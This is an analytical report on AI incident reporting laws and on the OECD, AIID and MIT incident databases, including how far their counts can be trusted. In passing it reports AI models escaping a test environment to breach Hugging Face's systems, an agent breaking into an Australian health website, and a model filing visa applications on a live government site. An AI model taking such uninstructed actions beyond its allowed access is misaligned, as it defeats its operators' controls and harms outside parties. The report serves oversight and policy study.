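California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents". *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the law's triggers require confirmed harm and that its numerical thresholds are high, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier models and created an agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). The federal government acted in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force called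 the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for that. NIST and two security agencies then published voluntary practices, which define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and the agencies also invite reports of near misses.

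### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal security test at OpenAI, the company's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the EU authorities. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI.

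| Scheme | What triggers it | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Any harm of the listed kinds | Probably an incident, with harm to property |
| EU duty for the most capable models | A serious incident | OpenAI notified the authorities |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident, which usually requires confirmed harm | Below the threshold, according to officials |
| US federal practices (voluntary, published later) | Uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Probably a control incident |

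The federal practices focus on what the AI did, while the other three schemes focus mostly on what it damaged. The federal approach is better for learning how models escape, because an escape can reveal the same flaw in a company's safeguards whether the model reaches a hospital's server or an empty one.

OpenAI's notification does not prove that EU law required one, since the wiki case suggests that the company sometimes reports more than it must. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. That seems right, because a model's escape would normally not meet the AI Act's definition if someone caught the model before it did any damage, however alarming the escape was.

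A notification can also lead to further questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

### Proposals for better regimes

GovAI argues that the public learned of the 2026 incidents only because researchers found them, or because companies and government testers chose to disclose them. It recommends that mandatory reporting regimes cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. After an incident, it wants follow-up to ensure that companies fix what failed and share the lessons. To encourage early and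 candid reports, it suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements that would give companies some legal protection for what they report.

Legal protection matters because, as Hoefer notes, a candid report on what failed, and when the company knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. It is hard to protect companies that report honestly without also protecting negligence, which is probably why GovAI proposes a pilot first.

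Gomez and colleagues examine whether the criteria for raising the alarm would catch the right incidents. They developed eight criteria that sort an incident into "escalate", "alert" or "discard", and applied them to ten cases. Five were classed as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The criteria worked well for single, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

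The proposed criteria worked less well for harm that builds up. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Any one image might count as moderate harm, and a scheme that judges incidents one by one would never escalate the case. The criteria therefore group incidents with a common cause, as EU rules for banks' computer failures already do. Gomez and colleagues report that this grouping led to escalation, even though the case did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so the decision seems to have rested on a judgement about total harm that the written criteria do not spell out. The test also can't show how many false alarms the scheme would raise in daily use, because it covered only ten cases, chosen by the people who designed the criteria.

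Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alert triggered by any such harm would be active all the time. Gomez and colleagues propose adopting a method from banking, where firms track fraud losses against a normal level and act when losses exceed an agreed limit.

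### What a common format could add

Most of what these proposals ask for needs a law, because the OECD's framework can't compel a report, require an independent investigation or grant a safe harbour. But regimes that cover near misses also need a way to record them, and the OECD's severity scale already starts at "hazard". California could keep its high threshold for mandatory reports and accept reports of less serious events on the same form.

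The framework also lets people other than developers report. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what goes wrong after release. They want reports from the whole chain of companies that deploy AI. The OECD's form has options for users, affected people, public-interest groups and regulators, so it could collect such reports with little change.

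The form is poorly suited to grouping related incidents. To see that forty small failures have one cause, an analyst needs to know which system and version was involved each time, but those items are optional. The form also has no item for earlier, related incidents. An authority that adopts the framework should require the system's name from any reporter who knows it, which includes every developer.

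The form is also poorly suited to slow, widespread harm. A report about chatbots and psychosis would be a single record whether it concerned one person or 500,000. It has an optional field for the number of people affected, but regulators would need the company to report that number every month and count it the same way each time.

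## What the record shows by 2026 and how far to trust it

In late 2026 the OECD was still developing open submission, so everything in AIM's record came from the news. The OECD labels AIM an "automated media discourse monitor", and its numbers are best read as a measure of how often the press reports harm from AI. That depends on what journalists choose to cover as well as on what AI does.

### More entries, but no larger share of the news

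The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares are growing, some are shrinking, and others rise and fall intermittently.

According to a secondary report of the OECD's figures, the monitor averaged 92 entries a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025, while entries fell slightly as a share of all AI news. The OECD (2026) described that share as stable at the AI research conference AAAI in January 2026. Either way, the amount of AI news must have grown by a factor of about 3.5 or more.

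Growth seems to have sped up since. The OECD's total rose from about 16,133 at the end of June 2026 to about 18,935 by 12 November. That is roughly 21 new entries a day, or 630 a month, nearly double the 2025 average, though re-labelling of old entries may account for some of the change. The 2025 average was about 11 a day, so the lower of the OECD's two published figures for daily output may be out of date.

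A theme that the OECD's paper describes as "declining" can lose share while its number of entries grows, so the decline is not evidence that anything became safer. Suppose self-driving cars made up 18% of entries in 2022 and 8% in 2025. The monthly total rose from 92 entries to 324 between those years, so entries about self-driving cars would have risen from about 17 a month to about 26. They would have fallen only if the share had dropped below about 5%. The shares of the 14 themes also have to add up to 100%, so a surge in deepfake stories lowers the share of every other theme even if nothing else changes.

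The share of all AI news that reports harm has the same weakness. AI news also covers product launches, investment and politics. If that coverage doubles while the number of people harmed stays the same, the share of stories about harm falls.

Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that these counts combine how likely an incident is to be reported, how widely people use the technology, and how often its use does harm. AIM's percentage chart roughly corrects for the likelihood of reporting, but not for how widely the technology is used.

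The count also depends on how strictly the software filters events. AIM examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps about 2% of them. If a new model or a reworded prompt raised that share to 3%, the count would rise by ten a day, or about half. The OECD has changed the software several times since 2023, so part of any long-term trend may come from those changes. Re-labelling the old entries should help, but only if the OECD uses the same version of the software for old and new entries.

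### Four doubtful entries

On 12 November 2026, AIM's front page listed 20 entries dated 9 and 10 November. Many of the labels look right. One incident was a scam in Türkiye, in which fraudsters hacked WhatsApp accounts and used AI to imitate the owners' writing. Another was a privacy breach in South Korea, where a government employee uploaded photos of 189 people to ChatGPT. Four other entries are more doubtful. They were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show several ways AIM can go wrong.

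AIM lists as an incident a plan by the Australian airline Qantas to cut 850 corporate jobs and outsource the work to Accenture in India, partly because of AI. The stated reason for the listing is that AI "directly led to a violation of labor rights through workforce reduction". AIM's software made two mistakes here. Qantas had not yet cut the jobs, according to AIM's own summary, and cutting jobs does not in itself violate anyone's labour rights. Until the first people lost their jobs, the plan arguably belonged among the hazards, where AIM listed a forecast from the same day that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI. After that, "incident" would be defensible, because the OECD's definitions cover financial loss and indirect effects, and so can include an outsourcing deal.

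The hazard about optical parts is harder to defend. Microsoft was lobbying the US government against a proposed ban on Chinese optical transceivers, components that AI data centres need. AIM classed this as a hazard because a foreign actor could misuse the parts to steal data or disrupt services. But a transceiver is not an AI system, and a compromised one would be just as dangerous in a data centre that ran no AI. The OECD's definition requires the danger to come from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. The classification therefore looks like a software error, although a test as loose as "could plausibly lead to" makes such errors easy.

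An entry dated 10 November concerns an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health department website in June. That day's news was that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced an AI regulator in response. The label "incident" fits the breach, but the date is five months late. This happened partly because the press returned to the breach when politicians acted on it, and partly because the software gave more weight to the breach than to the announcement. It could have classed the story as "complementary information", the category for responses to past incidents. If AIM also has an entry from June, it has counted the same breach twice.

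The fourth entry contradicts itself. Hyderabad's police commissioner warned banks about hackers who use AI agents, and AIM's summary describes the attacks as "resulting in significant financial fraud". Yet AIM labels the event a hazard because "no actual harm or incident has occurred yet". AIM may label each article separately but write the summary from several at once. If so, and if one article described real frauds while the others reported only the warning, both texts could be faithful to their sources. A final check that compared the summary with the label would catch this kind of error with little extra work.

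Seven of the 20 entries were hazards, close to the proportion in the whole database earlier in the year (5,312 of 14,530). A broader problem is that none of the seven describes a near miss. They are warnings from officials, forecasts, policy disputes and a Norwegian limit on new data centres. Two days of news is a small sample, but if it is typical, AIM's hazard count mostly measures how often people in the news worry about AI. That is worth knowing, but it is very different from a count of accidents that almost happened, which is why hazard reports are so useful in aviation.

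### What the news leaves out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record, and get that record to someone who will report it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be in scope. If 70% of cases passed each filter, only 12% would pass all six.

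The cases that get recorded tend to be sudden, dramatic and obviously about AI, with victims who speak English and have the means to complain. The paper contrasts these with a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist notices, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone noticing the pattern.

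To catch more cases, the OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, in addition to open submission. Court rulings would do little to capture cases like the credit example, where the people harmed never sue. Regulators' decisions are more likely to capture them, because a regulator can examine a lender's model without waiting for a victim to work out what happened.

Companies' disclosures are unlikely to fill the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents. Half of the incidents were of a type the company had not listed as a risk before or after the event. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, that figure was 98%.

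#### Languages and countries

AIM covers events outside the English-speaking world fairly well. The 20 entries from November cover 12 countries, including Bulgaria, Serbia and South Korea. None is from Africa or Latin America, though that could be chance in so small a sample. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases in general overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The OECD's main countermeasure is to rank news outlets within their own countries. This makes AIM's summaries of the events it finds fairer, but it doesn't help AIM find events in places where few outlets cover AI.

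#### Fashions in the news

Press interest in particular harms also rises and falls. When a few lawsuits make chatbots and teenagers a big story, editors run cases they would have ignored a year earlier. The OECD's "intermittent" themes could therefore reflect bursts of harm, bursts of media interest, or both, and AIM's percentage chart doesn't correct for this. The OECD seems aware of the problem, since its trends paper describes the patterns as changes in "proportional media coverage", not changes in risk.

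#### Late stories and duplicates

Stories often appear long after the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled AIM with two other databases and, where they knew both dates, compared the start of the harm with the date on the record. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the incidents had a gap of more than 485 days. AIM uses the date of publication, so its monthly charts are a poor guide to when harm happened.

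Late stories also create duplicate events, because AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days. A comparison with the AI Incident Database (AIID) indicates that the software's duplicate check misses many of them.

### AIM and its main alternatives

The AIID also relies mostly on news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes the same of a similar project, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository, which likewise takes submissions from the public. The AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes events that only potentially cause harm.

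The third tracker in the table below, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, takes the AIID's incidents and has a language model label them.

| | AIM | AIID | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A cluster of news articles | A harmful event or continuing episode, including later lawsuits | The AIID's incidents |
| What gets in | Events that software judges to be actual or plausible harm | Submitted reports that editors judge to be alleged harm or near harm | Whatever the AIID has accepted |
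| Size | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | Incident numbers up to 1,697 (September 2026) | Depends on the AIID |
| Main strength | Speed and range of countries | Human judgement and context | Consistent labels |

AIM is much larger than the AIID and the AIAAIC, partly because it clearly finds many incidents that their volunteers miss. Of the 9,001 incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' pool, 6,129, or about two-thirds, came from AIM and matched nothing in the other two databases, though some of these may be stories about general trends.

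The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on a small group of enthusiasts. By the first half of 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Their interests can shape the record much as editors' interests shape AIM's. Two of the five newest entries on the AIID home page in September 2026 were about American police officers who had used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track women they knew. The news report for one case dated from October 2022, which suggests that a contributor had gone looking for such stories.

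That entry also shows an advantage of the AIID. People can add a case years later and date it to when it happened, which matters when AI's role emerges slowly. Another September entry concerns a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024. News coverage of the attacker's trial two years later reported that he had used ChatGPT to plan it.

Databases with human editors have problems too. An AI Incident Database (AIID) analysis of reports from 1996 to 2024 lists incomplete counts among its limitations. Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told TIME in January 2026 that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of those. In the same article, Simon Mylius, an MIT-affiliated researcher, complained that the database lumps together technologies as different as chatbots and autonomous vehicles, which makes trends hard to see. Sidhu and colleagues add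 that the AIID hosts several classification schemes but that none has been applied to every incident.

The MIT tracker is an attempt to fix this. It sorts incidents into seven risk domains and 24 subdomains, and by whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. This makes it the easiest of the three for comparing kinds of harm, but it covers only incidents submitted to the AIID.

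### The same cases in two databases

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* has the best side-by-side test of AIM and the AIID. Several of its contributors work on the AIID or at MIT, so they may favour those trackers, but the paper gives enough detail for readers to judge. The team searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

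| | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 8 | 77 | 2 | 12 |
| Distinct cases involving individuals | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

For 2025, AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as the AIID but half as many distinct cases. The rest of AIM's 77 entries were duplicates, such as further reports of the same deaths and lawsuits, or general articles about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. The comparison is not quite even, because the AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts, which the description of AIM's three does not mention. The AIM search also relied on AIM's own labels for country and type of harm, so it would have missed any case with a wrong label. Still, AIM's entries rose nearly tenfold while the distinct cases among them rose from one to three.

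The AIID had a different problem, in that three of its 12 entries for 2025 described general patterns. One of these rested on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The team's software added up the people harmed and got a total of between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, compared with two in 2024. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase.

Neither database could show whether chatbots had become more dangerous to use, so the team made a separate estimate from surveys, web traffic and OpenAI's published data. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The estimated number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every other chatbot behaves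 like ChatGPT. The team's model gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

The paper concludes that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right here, since 77 entries is far fewer than the estimated millions of bad responses. But a lower bound so far below the estimate is almost no help in judging the trend, and anyone who wants to check AIM's trends for duplicates has to do much of the work by hand. Visitors can download at most 100 results from AIM at a time, so the team had to assemble its copy in pieces.
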